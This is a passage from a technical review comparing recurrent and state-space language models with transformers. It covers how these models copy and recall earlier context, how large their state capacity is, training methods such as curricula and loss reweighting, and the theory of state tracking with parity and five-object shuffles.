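In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models with one behavioural probe. Each prompt repeated a single token several times, with random tokens in between, and ended with that same token. A model that copies from its context should favour the tokens that came right after the earlier repetitions. All seven models did. Four were transformers, and the others were Mamba-130M, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and RecurrentGemma-9B, which combines recurrent layers with attention over a limited window. Mistral favoured tokens that followed late repetitions, while Falcon-Mamba favoured those that followed early ones.

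The ablations that followed were much the same in spirit as the tests on Llama and Falcon-Mamba. In the transformers, Bajaj and colleagues silenced up to 100 heads with the strongest induction behaviour, and the probability of the copied tokens fell by more than it did with random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons. Recurrent layers have no such heads, so the team used gradients to estimate how strongly each channel affected the probability of the correct token, in either direction, and silenced the top 1%, 5% or 10%. These are the reductions in the copying signal:

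| Model | Share of channels silenced | Top-ranked channels | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 1% | 68% | −92% (the signal rose) |
| Mamba-130M | 5% | 98% | 6% |
| Mamba-130M | 10% | 94% | 58% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 1% | 11% | 36% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 10% | 90% | 39% |

At 5%, the contrast between removing top-ranked and random channels is large in both models. At 1%, it's unreliable, because removing random channels nearly doubled Mamba's signal and hurt Falcon3-Mamba more than removing the top-ranked ones did. The ranking also biases the test toward the conclusion, because it selects the channels with the largest estimated effect on the probability of the right token. Removing them is likely to change that probability more than removing random ones, whether or not they perform a lookup. Bajaj and colleagues say that the channels are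 not a one-to-one counterpart of induction heads. Their results support the claim that copying in recurrent models depends on a small part of the network, as Bick and colleagues found for retrieval, but they can't show whether copying takes one step or two.

### Why the two accounts disagree

Arora and colleagues and Bick and colleagues each offered an explanation for the conflict between their studies. Bick and colleagues point to the models each group studied. Arora's group trained networks of up to three layers on synthetic tasks, while Bick's group tested pretrained models on natural benchmarks, and a shallow model may solve a synthetic task differently from how a language model retrieves information. Bick's group still considers synthetic tasks useful for finding out what an architecture can express.

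Arora and colleagues suggest that the structure of natural text may account for the induction-like mechanism that Bick's group saw in Mamba models trained on text. Related words are often several words apart, and the distance varies. For example, "John had some chicken" and "John decided to have chicken" link "John" and "chicken" at different distances. On Associative Treecall, their task with variable distances, a Mamba without its convolution learned to bind in the first layer and retrieve in the second. But Falcon-Mamba and Llamba have convolutions, and the small Mamba models that kept theirs still did the lookup in one layer on the same task, which weakens this explanation.

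| | Arora and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Bick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent models | Mamba, up to three layers, trained on recall | Mamba-130M, pretrained | Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B, pretrained |
| Input | Random one-token keys and values | Random one-token pairs that repeat | Lettered answer options, each several tokens long |
| Method | Restoring single vectors | Path patching | Pruning, silencing and masking heads |
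| Where binding happens | In the retrieving layer, in the convolution | In the retrieving layer, in the convolution | In an earlier layer, at the end of the segment |

Wang's study uses a pretrained model, like Bick's, but tests it on one-token pairs, like Arora's, and its results agree with Arora's. This suggests that the input matters more than pretraining. A short convolution can join two adjacent tokens but not a six-token answer option or dictionary entry, so some earlier layer has to collect the pieces. If so, the two groups found two procedures that the same model could use for different inputs. But the evidence is thin, because Wang's circuit comes from a model about one-fiftieth the size of Falcon-Mamba, and Bick's group didn't intervene on the convolutions.

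### An experiment that would decide it

Neither group ran its interventions on the other's kind of model. This could be done with Pythia and Mamba models of a few hundred million to 2.8 billion parameters, which were trained on the same text. Comparing them would avoid two problems with the current evidence, that Llamba was trained to imitate a transformer and that Falcon-Mamba has no matching transformer.

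The test would corrupt a key in the prompt and then restore one vector at a time, at every layer boundary and at the output of each convolution, as Arora's group did in two-layer models. It would use keys and values of one token each, then of two, four and eight tokens, with the pairs otherwise unchanged. Dictionary prompts would suit this better than MMLU, where models of this size may score too close to chance to show a drop.

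If input length explains the conflict, restoring the vector at the end of a pair, before the retrieving layer, should recover Mamba's answer for long pairs and have no effect on one-token pairs. If pretraining leads recurrent models to gather each pair's information at its end before retrieving it, restoring that vector should recover the answer at every length, including one token, which would contradict Wang's circuit. If restoring it fails at every length, pretrained Mamba models can use the two-step route that Bick's group isolated but normally don't.

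Training two-layer Mamba models from scratch on the same long pairs would complete the test. If they also learned to gather in the first layer and retrieve in the second, the procedure would require neither depth nor natural text, and researchers could study it in small models trained on a better-chosen task instead of in large ones.

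## Whether the recall gap comes from storage or from training

Interventions on pretrained models show where a model joins a key to its value, but they don't explain why recurrent models recall less than transformers. The state may be too small, or ordinary training may leave most of it unused. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by keeping the state size fixed, training the model for recall, and measuring how much of the recall gap disappears.

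### Repeated word pairs in natural text

In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same text and looked for tokens that a model could predict by recall. These tokens, about 6.4% of the total, completed a word pair that had already appeared in the same passage and had appeared at most 1,250 times in the training data. The frequency limit excluded pairs such as "of the", which a model can memorise.

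On those tokens, a transformer with 360 million parameters had a perplexity of 1.98, compared with 3.83 for Hyena, a gated convolution model of the same size. On all other tokens they were nearly the same, at 10.62 and 10.75. Extra parameters didn't close the gap, since a transformer with 70 million parameters recalled better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. Arora and colleagues attributed the gap to Hyena's filters, which are the same for every input and can't adjust to the distance between the two occurrences of a pair.

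That explanation doesn't cover newer recurrent models, whose state updates depend on the input. Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the analysis with four of them: linear attention with a forget gate, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. They put each one, and softmax attention, in the same transformer-style block, then trained 20-layer models on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages, in windows of 4,096 tokens. By nearly the same definition, 1.7% of tokens in this text were recall tokens. The figure was 3.8% on part of the collection that *Zoology* used, so the kind of text explains much of the difference.

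The recurrent models' average disadvantage on recall tokens was 0.12 to 0.22 nats, but it depended strongly on distance. The gap was 0.07 to 0.15 nats when the earlier occurrence was less than 512 tokens back and 0.33 to 0.56 nats when it was further back.

They also followed individual rare tokens from their first mention to their second. If the second mention was at least 512 tokens later and came after a different token, the recurrent models' losses were only 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher than softmax attention's. If the same token came before both mentions, their losses were 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher. At a difference of 0.85 nats, a model typically gives the right token less than half the probability that softmax attention does. The recurrent models are therefore weak mainly at using an exact preceding token to look up what followed it earlier, which is what an induction head does.

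Question answering also depended on the cue. For a question about who played the Goblin King in the film *Labyrinth*, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced "David Bowie" with "Syrup Check" throughout the accompanying document, so that a model could give the new answer only by reading it there. They did the same for about 1,200 such questions. With the original prompts, softmax attention gave the replacement answer 16.4% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 14.4%. When the prompt was the four words just before the answer in the document, such as "Goblin King (played by", the scores rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. A benchmark with only ordinary questions can therefore hide most of the difference between the two mechanisms.

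### What one recurrent layer can hold

To measure capacity, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small models directly on MQAR with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The limit of about 32 pairs for a state of 1,024 entries changed in proportion when they used states of 256 and 4,096 entries. For a state of $S$ entries, plain linear attention and DeltaNet recalled about

$$\frac{S}{32}\ \text{pairs}$$

Accuracy fell gradually as the number of pairs grew, as it would if interference were building up. Most models with the same state size stayed close to the same line as the width varied from 32 to 512, the number of parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million, and the number of heads from 1 to 16. With a vocabulary of 32,768, recall fell slightly to about $S/36$ pairs, in line with the recall law that Koren and colleagues derived for Mamba.

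Each layer in the 340-million-parameter language models has eight heads, each with a 128 × 128 state, for a total of 131,072 entries. The $S/36$ rule predicts that such a layer can recall about 3,600 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer of this size on MQAR and gradually increased the number of pairs. At 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet recalled 3,442 and plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

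The counting bound allows far more. If each entry has 16 bits and each value is one of 16,000 tokens (half of the models' 32,000-token vocabulary), the ceiling for perfect recall is

$$\frac{131{,}072 \times 16}{\log_2 16{,}000} \approx \frac{2{,}097{,}152}{14} \approx 150{,}000\ \text{pairs}$$

DeltaNet reached about 2% of the ceiling calculated at 16 bits per entry. That ceiling depends heavily on the assumed precision, because noise may make most of the 16 bits useless. With only one usable bit per entry, the ceiling would be about 9,400 pairs, and DeltaNet would have reached more than a third of it.

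A transformer's softmax layer of the same width caches 2,048 numbers per token, so 131,072 numbers would cover only 64 tokens, or 32 pairs. DeltaNet stored over a hundred times as many pairs in a state of that size, but it got 16% of the answers wrong.

### The same state, used well and badly

Copying follows nearly the same rule, and small models copy about $S/30$ tokens correctly. Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained single layers, the same size as those in the language models, to copy 4,096 random tokens. They froze the state once the copy began, so it could decay only while the model was reading the source.

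| Layer (131,072 state entries) | Tokens copied correctly, of 4,096 | Key channels that lose half their content within one token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3,743 | no decay |
| DeltaNet | 3,701 | no decay |
| Gated DeltaNet (one forget gate per head) | 3,605 | 0% |
| Linear attention, one forget gate per head | 3,428 | 0% |
| Linear attention, one forget gate per channel | 2,738 | 30.7% |
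| Kimi Delta Attention (one forget gate per channel) | 1,988 | 43.7% |

All six layers have the same nominal state size, but the two that copied the fewest tokens learned to erase much of their state almost immediately. Kimi Delta Attention kept about 72 of the 128 channels in each head (56%) and copied 53% as many tokens as plain linear attention. Linear attention with a gate per channel kept about 70% of its channels and copied 73% as many tokens as the plain version. The shortfall in copying is therefore about what a smaller state would produce, and training is what made the state smaller.

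Switching the decay off after training lowered Kimi Delta Attention's accuracy from 48.5% to 0.4%, presumably because the rest of the layer had adapted to having those channels erased. The same design was the best recurrent model on ordinary text and most of the reading benchmarks, so a good language-modelling score is weak evidence that a layer uses its state well.

In a second copying experiment, Lindqvist and Orvieto gave each of the pretrained language models a passage of natural text twice in a row and scored its next-token predictions on the second copy. On passages of 2,048 tokens, softmax attention got 95.4% right and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy was close to 50%, about what it scored on a passage it had not seen before. Softmax attention also fell, to 33%, because the passage and its copy together were longer than its training window.

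They then fine-tuned both models to copy passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. DeltaNet's accuracy at 4,096 tokens rose to 99.8% with the same architecture and state, and softmax attention's reached 100%. On longer passages, softmax attention's accuracy fell to 3% at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet's declined gradually to 62% at 16,384. Further training on longer passages brought DeltaNet to 98% at 16,384 tokens and 77% at 32,768.

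This is the clearest evidence that ordinary training leaves capacity unused. However, the fine-tuning also lowered DeltaNet's next-token accuracy from 49.4% to 22.4% when it had no passage to copy from. The experiment shows that the state can hold a long passage, but not that a model can do this and still predict ordinary text well.

### Rewarding recall during language-model training

Recall tokens have very little influence on the training loss. They make up 1.7% of the text, and the recurrent models' loss on each is 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than that of attention models. Closing this gap would lower the average loss by only 0.002 to 0.004 nats, out of about 2.4. A slight improvement in predicting common words would lower it more.

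Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two ways to strengthen the incentive, at first only in the last 20% of training. One was to copy passages averaging 64 tokens to later places in the same training window, so that repeats made up about 10% of the text. This raised the share of recall tokens to 2.86%.

The other, which they call Thresholded LongCE, gives extra weight to tokens that are easier to predict with distant context. For each token $y_i$, it compares the probability the model assigns with the full context and with a window of at most 512 tokens:

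$$\Delta_i = \log p_{\text{full}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{short}}(y_i)$$

A token's loss counts $e^{\Delta_i}$ times, up to a maximum of five, if $\Delta_i$ is more than 1, and once otherwise. The rule also ignores tokens with fewer than 128 tokens of short context. If the right token has a probability of 0.1 with the short window and 0.4 with the full context, its loss counts four times. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, the loss counts once. The rule can strengthen only recall that the model can already do to some extent, because a distant cue that the model can't yet use doesn't raise the right token's probability.

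Averaged over the four recurrent designs, repetition raised accuracy on extracting facts from documents by 10.9 percentage points, and reweighting raised accuracy on questions about a document by 4.6 points. Together they raised accuracy by 18.5 points on fact extraction and 5.2 points on document questions. All four designs ended up with lower losses on distant recall tokens than a softmax model with standard training.

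Softmax attention also improved when it received the same training, however. This is the gap in loss on recall tokens at least 512 tokens from their earlier occurrence, in nats:

| Recurrent model | Standard training, against standard softmax | Both changes, against standard softmax | Both changes, against softmax with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Linear attention with forget gate | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.34 |
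| Gated DeltaNet | 0.39 | −0.09 | 0.28 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 0.33 | −0.15 | 0.22 |

The middle column supports Lindqvist and Orvieto's statement that the changes close the gap to a standard transformer. The last column is the fairer test of the architectures, and by that measure the changes removed only 29% to 40% of the gap.

Kimi Delta Attention's accuracy on document extraction rose with longer exposure to both changes, from 21.0% with standard training to 39.1% when the changes came only at the end and 48.9% when they were used from the start. A standard softmax model scored 52.1%, and one that got both changes at the end scored 65.4%.

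The changes made the models slightly worse at ordinary text. Average perplexity on two standard tests rose by 2.0 across the recurrent models, which started at around 28 to 33. For Kimi Delta Attention, the loss on held-out text rose by 0.054 nats, about 25 times the reduction it would get from matching softmax attention on recall tokens. This helps explain why ordinary training doesn't produce the recall that these models are capable of. Most of these comparisons used a single training run for each setting, so small differences between settings mean little.

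Multiplying the loss on recall tokens by five, without adding repeated text, raised document extraction by 2.6 points in Kimi Delta Attention. Repeating sentences raised it by 10.1 points and increased held-out loss slightly less. The models seem to benefit more from examples of copying whole passages than from heavier penalties on the few recall tokens that text already contains.

### Failures when the model writes its own answer

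Most of the copying tests used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous token at every step. When a model generates an answer by itself, one wrong token can lead to errors in the rest. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore hid numbers, random identifiers or pairs of words in long texts and scored recall both with teacher forcing and when the model generated the answer itself.

Kimi Delta Attention trained with both changes throughout predicted 98.1% of answer tokens correctly under teacher forcing, up from 91.9%. With the standard prompts, it got the whole answer right only 54.4% of the time, up from 37.2%. Part of the difference arises because a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. At 95% accuracy per token, a ten-token answer is fully correct only 60% of the time if the errors are independent.

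Some failures had no such explanation. When the task was to find a number in natural text, the same model answered 99% of questions correctly with 2,000 tokens of text, 40% with 4,000, and 97% with 8,000. At 4,000 tokens, the two changes lowered Gated DeltaNet's score from 72% to 4% when the prompt ended with a colon, but raised it from 62% to 88% when the prompt was the exact words before the answer. If the state were full, accuracy should fall as the text gets longer, and it shouldn't depend on whether the prompt ends with a colon. These look like failures to start the answer correctly, though the experiments don't establish the cause.

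### A curriculum of increasing distance

Boesch and Wee found a more extreme example of capacity left unused by training in very small models. They trained two-layer versions of Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 on inputs of 64 to 256 tokens, each containing only four key-value pairs followed by filler tokens and a query. All three scored between 0.017 and 0.019, where guessing gives 0.019, while attention scored 1.000. Yet a single Gated DeltaNet layer of the same kind had stored 32 pairs almost perfectly when there was no filler.

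Boesch and Wee attribute the failure to interference and weak supervision. The model has to learn to store the pairs and ignore the filler, but the only training signal is one answer at the end, by which time the filler has overwritten the pairs. They therefore trained with random distances between the pairs and the query, from zero to the maximum, and still tested at the maximum. With this distance curriculum, the accuracy of a Gated DeltaNet cell that reads in both directions rose from 0.021 to 1.000 with the same architecture and training budget.

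With the curriculum, seven of ten runs reached an accuracy above 0.8, and the other three scored 0.58, 0.13 and 0.06. Boesch and Wee also tried another way of strengthening the signal, asking four questions per sequence instead of one at a fixed distance, and one run in ten succeeded. Combining the two methods gave six successes in ten, so the range of distances seems to matter more than the number of questions. At a success rate of one in ten, a study that trained three models would have all three fail 73% of the time, and might report that the architecture can't do the task.

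Longer inputs needed a more careful curriculum. At 256 tokens, choosing the distance at random failed in all nine runs, but increasing it gradually worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, the gradual schedule failed in all six runs because it increased the distance regardless of the model's accuracy. When the schedule increased the distance only while accuracy stayed above 0.6, all six runs succeeded. So the apparent limit on length came from the schedule, at least up to 512 tokens.

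They report that a curriculum of this kind also worked in language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, which they had converted from transformers. But those models scored at chance on tokens outside their training range. They had learned to look up particular symbols rather than to recall in general. Transformers can also train unreliably. A small one with relative positions succeeded in only six of ten runs when the distance varied.

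### Better starting weights, other objectives and a second reading

Three earlier methods also improve recall without enlarging the state. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, changed only the initial weights. They noticed that a Mamba model that failed to copy used only recent tokens, and that replacing one of its layers with attention made copying easy. They therefore initialized Mamba with almost no decay and with correlated read and write vectors, so that each layer began close to plain linear attention. For Mamba-2, they also initialized the convolution to pass each token through unchanged.

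With these starting weights, a Mamba-2 with 32 state entries per channel copied about as well as one with 512 entries and the usual weights. Copying capacity also grew with state size, which it had hardly done before. The longest strings the model could learn to copy rose from under 1,000 tokens to about 4,000, and the longest MQAR sequences from about 900 tokens to 1,800 or more. Parnichkun and colleagues traced a recall failure to Mamba's initial decay rates, and that finding explains why the method works. A conventional Mamba reached a similar level if it was first trained on ordinary text, and some layers of pretrained models had developed the same structure by themselves. But even the improved models couldn't copy strings much longer than those in their training data.

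Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Birdie*, changed the training objective. They point out that a model can predict most tokens from nearby words, and that the usual cleaning of training data removes duplicated text, where copying would help. They mix several tasks into pretraining, including copying a passage, restoring shuffled text and retrieving the words between two given markers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the proportions of these tasks during training. Some layers also read the prompt in both directions.

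In the hardest test of the Birdie training method, models had to retrieve up to 32 phone numbers from 16,384 tokens. Recurrent models did much better with Birdie than with ordinary next-token training, but they still trailed transformers, and the gap grew with the number of phone numbers. As in the phone book test of Jelassi and colleagues, the phone numbers contain far too few bits to fill the recurrent state, so the growing gap isn't evidence that the state was full.

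Just Read Twice, a 2024 method from Simran Arora's group, has the model read the whole prompt a second time, when it already knows the question. According to Boesch and Wee, this closes most of the recall gap for recurrent language models. The result doesn't settle whether the gap comes from storage or from training, because the second reading reduces how much the model has to store and also makes it easier to learn what to store. Boesch and Wee tested cells that read in both directions, which gives them the question early. When the filler reused the stored keys, a gradual curriculum succeeded in nine of ten runs whether or not the cell could read backwards.

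### Decay as a rival explanation

Sridhar and Johansen (2026), in *Echo*, argue that recurrent models lose facts mainly because each update shrinks the old state, not because of storage or training. They call the resulting collapse in accuracy beyond a certain distance the memory cliff. They trained a small Mamba-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and tested it on longer ones with a single fact to retrieve. Accuracy was 88.6% at 64 tokens, 66.9% at 512 and 2.0% at 2,048. One fact can't fill the state, so capacity doesn't explain this result.

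The proposed alternative replaces some layers with a memory that never decays. It adds up the products $v_t k_t^\top$, as linear attention does, and also the products $k_t k_t^\top$, which record how much the keys overlap. For each query, it uses the second sum to correct for the overlap, in effect solving a regression from keys to values. A further step amplifies patterns that persist over time. A model with these layers still scored 65.1% at 4,096 tokens.

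The evidence doesn't isolate the effect of decay. Accuracy also fell from 88.5% to 5.0% over the same range in a third model, which combined Mamba-2 with ordinary attention, although an attention cache doesn't decay. At least part of the drop must therefore come from testing models on sequences up to 64 times longer than those they trained on. In a second experiment, Boesch and Wee trained Mamba-2 models with 50 million parameters on MQAR and got about 3% accuracy at every distance from 64 to 4,096 tokens. If decay were the cause, accuracy should be higher at short distances, so they note that these flat results are more consistent with models that never learned the task. Mamba-2 has solved MQAR in several other studies.

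Decay can cause recall failures, but its rate isn't fixed by the architecture either; it is learned in training. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying experiment, linear attention with one gate per head learned a half-life of about 200,000 tokens in most heads, and Gated DeltaNet learned half-lives above a billion. The designs with a gate for each channel didn't learn such long half-lives in a large share of their channels.

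The regression memory also has limits. Its sums stay exact however long the input gets, as Sridhar and Johansen say, but the layer can't always recover every pair from them. In their 50-million-parameter model, each head's keys have 56 dimensions, so a head can give exact answers for at most 56 unrelated keys. The MQAR tests never used more than 32 pairs, so the perfect scores show that the layer learns easily but don't test its capacity.

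### Limits that training has not removed

Training can bring a recurrent layer up to the $S/32$ line, but nothing in these studies brought one substantially past it. The line comes from models trained only on recall, and changing their width, parameter count or heads hardly moved it. Changing the update rule also had little effect, altering the number of tokens copied by small models by about 6% at most. Recalling twice as many pairs takes twice as much state. Since the line is far below the counting bound, a different kind of memory might do better.

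Neither storage nor training explains some of the differences well. On two of the harder tests with several hidden keys, the recurrent models gave at most a few correct answers, whichever training changes Lindqvist and Orvieto used, while softmax attention reached up to 99% on one of the tests. The recurrent models failed even in texts of 2,000 tokens, which can contain at most 1,000 separate one-token pairs, less than a third of what a single layer can learn to store. Training for longer on more varied recall tasks might close this gap, but the study doesn't test that.

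Whether storage limits recall in ordinary text depends on the text's length. A window of 4,096 tokens contains about 70 recall tokens, but a model can't predict which pairs will recur, so it may have to store most of them. The window has at most about 4,100 neighbouring pairs, slightly more than one layer can hold. If capacity adds up across layers, as Koren and colleagues found for Mamba, the 20 layers of a 340-million-parameter model could hold about 73,000 pairs. Training is therefore more likely than storage to explain the recall gap at the lengths these models trained on.

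A document of 128,000 tokens has more neighbouring pairs than all 20 layers could hold, even if they stored nothing else. Many of those pairs are predictable and don't need storing, so the real limit is higher than this count implies, but at some length the model can keep only part of the information. Training can improve which part it keeps, but the model has to discard the rest before it reads a question at the end of the document. If it didn't keep the answer, it can recover it only by rereading the document or looking it up elsewhere.

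## State tracking, where recurrent models can have the advantage

State tracking means keeping the current result of a sequence of updates, which a model can do while forgetting most of its input. If a text reports 1,000 flips of a light switch, the model only needs to remember whether the light is on now. Several popular recurrent models can't reliably track even the light switch, although the task seems ideal for a fixed-size state because the result takes up the same space however long the sequence is.

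The standard version of the light-switch problem is parity, in which a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd. A recurrence with a single number solves it:

$$h_t = (1-2x_t)\,h_{t-1}, \qquad h_0 = 1$$

The factor is 1 when the input $x_t$ is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so each 1 flips the sign of $h$ and each 0 leaves it unchanged. For the input 1 0 1 1, the state goes from 1 to −1, −1, 1 and −1. The final −1 means the number of 1s is odd. The state is always exactly 1 or −1, so rounding errors never build up.

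A forget-gate recurrence can compute parity by writing nothing to the state and using a gate value of −1 for every 1 in the input. Mamba and gated linear attention can't do this, because their gates lie between 0 and 1. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this limit in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. The eigenvalues of a transition are the factors by which it stretches, shrinks or flips the state along particular directions, and for a forget gate they are the gate values. If every eigenvalue is a non-negative real number, no finite-precision model with linear updates and a fixed number of layers can solve parity for all input lengths.

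The proof uses an unbroken run of 1s. The correct answer alternates between odd and even, but if the same non-negative transition updates the state at every step, the state converges or grows in one direction. For example, a state that decays by a factor of 0.9 and adds 1 at each step approaches 10. In half-precision arithmetic it stops changing after about 50 tokens, so the output can no longer alternate. A state without decay could count the 1s, but the count would grow without limit, and the model would have to learn to tell odd numbers from even ones at any size.

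### Shuffles of five objects

The $S_5$ word problem is a harder test than parity, with 120 states instead of two. A model reads a series of shuffles of five objects and reports the final arrangement. Boesch and Wee gave their small cells this task when they checked that a short convolution does not harm state tracking.

The result of a series of swaps can depend on their order. Swapping the first two objects in A B C and then the last two gives B C A, while the reverse order gives C A B.

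Computer scientists measure the difficulty of such problems by the depth of the circuits that solve them. Depth is the number of steps that must run one after another when the rest run in parallel. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of one fixed depth can solve at every input length, with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. The circuits can use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least $k$ of their inputs are 1. Parity is in TC⁰ because such a circuit can test for every possible count of 1s at the same time.

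In the class NC¹, each gate has two inputs and the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. The shuffle problem is in NC¹ because a circuit can repeatedly combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into shuffles of five objects. So if fixed-depth threshold circuits could solve the shuffle problem at all lengths, they could solve every problem in NC¹, which is widely conjectured to be impossible.

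Tracking shuffled objects becomes difficult once there are five. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) explains that tracking problems are in TC⁰ when their group of updates is solvable. The group of shuffles is solvable for up to four objects but not for five.

Earlier work had shown that fixed-depth threshold circuits can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers if the number of bits in its arithmetic grows only logarithmically with input length. So, if the conjecture holds, no such transformer can solve the shuffle problem at all lengths. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that S4 (an older state-space model) and Mamba have the same limit.

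Unrolling a state-space model's recurrence shows that a fixed-depth threshold circuit (the class TC⁰) can simulate the model if it can multiply the model's transitions together. Mamba's transitions are diagonal matrices, so multiplying them means multiplying separate lists of ordinary numbers, which such a circuit can do. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, and computing a power of one fixed matrix is also in TC⁰. The argument fails when the transitions are arbitrary matrices that change with the input.

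The result applies to some practical problems, such as tracking a chessboard from a list of moves. Merrill and colleagues encode shuffles as chess moves by putting a rook and four queens on the back rank and swapping any two of them with a fixed series of legal moves. Tracking the board is as hard as the shuffle problem, at least if the notation gives only the starting and ending squares of each move. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make tracking easier.

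Merrill and colleagues also trained models on three groups of 60 elements each. One was $A_5$, the group of even shuffles of five objects, whose problem is also outside TC⁰ under the conjecture. For each input length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy. A classical recurrent network and a modified S4 whose whole transition matrix depended on the input each needed one layer at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the input got longer, both on $A_5$ and on a second group whose problem is in TC⁰ but whose updates don't commute. Either these architectures can't express the fixed-depth solution for the second group, or training doesn't find it.

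### Transitions that flip, swap and rotate

Grazzi and colleagues widened the eigenvalue range from $[0, 1]$ to $[-1, 1]$. In Mamba, this means replacing a decay factor $s$ with $2s-1$. In DeltaNet, it means doubling the write strength, so that $\beta_t$ can reach 2. Neither change adds any computation.

A delta-rule layer can then swap stored items. Its transition is $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$. Take a state with three slots containing A, B and C, and the key $(1/\sqrt2,\,-1/\sqrt2,\,0)$. With $\beta_t = 2$, the transition is

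$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

With a write strength of $\beta_t = 2$ and a unit key along the difference between the first two slots, the update reflects the state in a mirror perpendicular to the key, which turns A B C into B A C. With $\beta_t = 1$, the largest value in ordinary DeltaNet, the same key projects the state onto that mirror. This leaves the average of A and B in both of the first two slots, so their order is lost.

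Grazzi and colleagues trained models on strings of 3 to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. Besides parity, they used modular arithmetic, which requires a model to evaluate sums such as 3+2+4 modulo 5. These are the best scores of three runs, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.022 | 0.031 |
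| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, modified | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, modified | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| sLSTM (nonlinear recurrent network) | – | 1.000 | 0.787 |

Modified Mamba still did poorly on arithmetic, as the theory predicts. Repeating one transition with real eigenvalues can make a state alternate between two values, but counting modulo 3 requires a cycle of three, so the state has to rotate by a third of a turn at each step. Diagonal matrices with real entries can't do this. Two successive reflections in different mirrors produce a rotation, and DeltaNet can apply one at each of two tokens because each number in a sum comes with an operator.

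Shuffles were harder because a shuffle that moves $k$ objects takes up to $k-1$ reflections, while a single swap takes one. When the input contained only swaps, a one-layer modified DeltaNet learned to track all 120 arrangements, while a five-layer DeltaNet with the original eigenvalue range barely worked beyond its training length. When the input contained arbitrary shuffles, no model got a whole sequence of even 30 right. When each shuffle was spread over four tokens, which gave the model four reflections per shuffle, a five-layer modified DeltaNet succeeded up to about 50 shuffles. Mamba did badly on every version of the task, with or without negative eigenvalues.

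*DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) applies several reflections per token by producing several keys and applying the delta rule once for each. With $n$ reflections per token, one layer can track any shuffles that move at most $n+1$ objects, so two are enough for three objects and four for five. Siems and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 128 shuffles and tested them on up to 512. The results for three and five objects matched the theory, but shuffles of four objects and even shuffles of five (those made of an even number of swaps) needed only two reflections, fewer than the theorem suggests. Both of these sets of shuffles correspond to the rotations of a solid shape, such as a cube's 24 rotations for four objects, and two reflections can produce any rotation in three dimensions.

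Siems and colleagues checked whether a trained model used this shortcut. In the model that tracked four objects, one head had both write strengths close to 2 for all 24 shuffles, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in its keys. Both results would be expected from a layer that rotates a solid.

Adding layers helped much less than adding reflections. DeltaNet couldn't learn shuffles of four objects with five layers. With two layers it did poorly even on three objects, although the same paper proves that two layers are enough. Models restricted to eigenvalues between 0 and 1 failed at the training length, however many reflections they had. However, the running time of DeltaProduct's recurrence grows in proportion to the number of reflections.

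RWKV-7 gives each coordinate its own decay and its own erase strength, so the transition is not limited to reflections and can, for example, copy one part of the state over another. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that one layer can solve the shuffle problem and that a fixed number of layers can recognise any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with finitely many states can check. In a repeat of Merrill and colleagues' layer-counting experiment, RWKV-7 needed fewer layers than transformers, S4 and Mamba, but slightly more than classical recurrent networks. The proofs apply to the architecture more than to the released models, which allow only part of the range of negative eigenvalues because training was unstable with the full range.

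*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) treats pairs of state entries as complex numbers, so that each token can rotate every pair by an angle computed from the input. Rotating a pair by half a turn at every 1 solves parity. The layer can get the same output by rotating the read and write vectors by the accumulated angles instead of rotating the state, much as transformers do with rotary position embeddings. On a scale where 100 is perfect, Mamba-3 scored 100 on parity and 98.5 on modular arithmetic. Mamba-2 scored 0.9 and 47.8, and Mamba-3 without the rotations scored 2.3 and 1.5. A Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues scored slightly higher than Mamba-3 on arithmetic, at 99.3.

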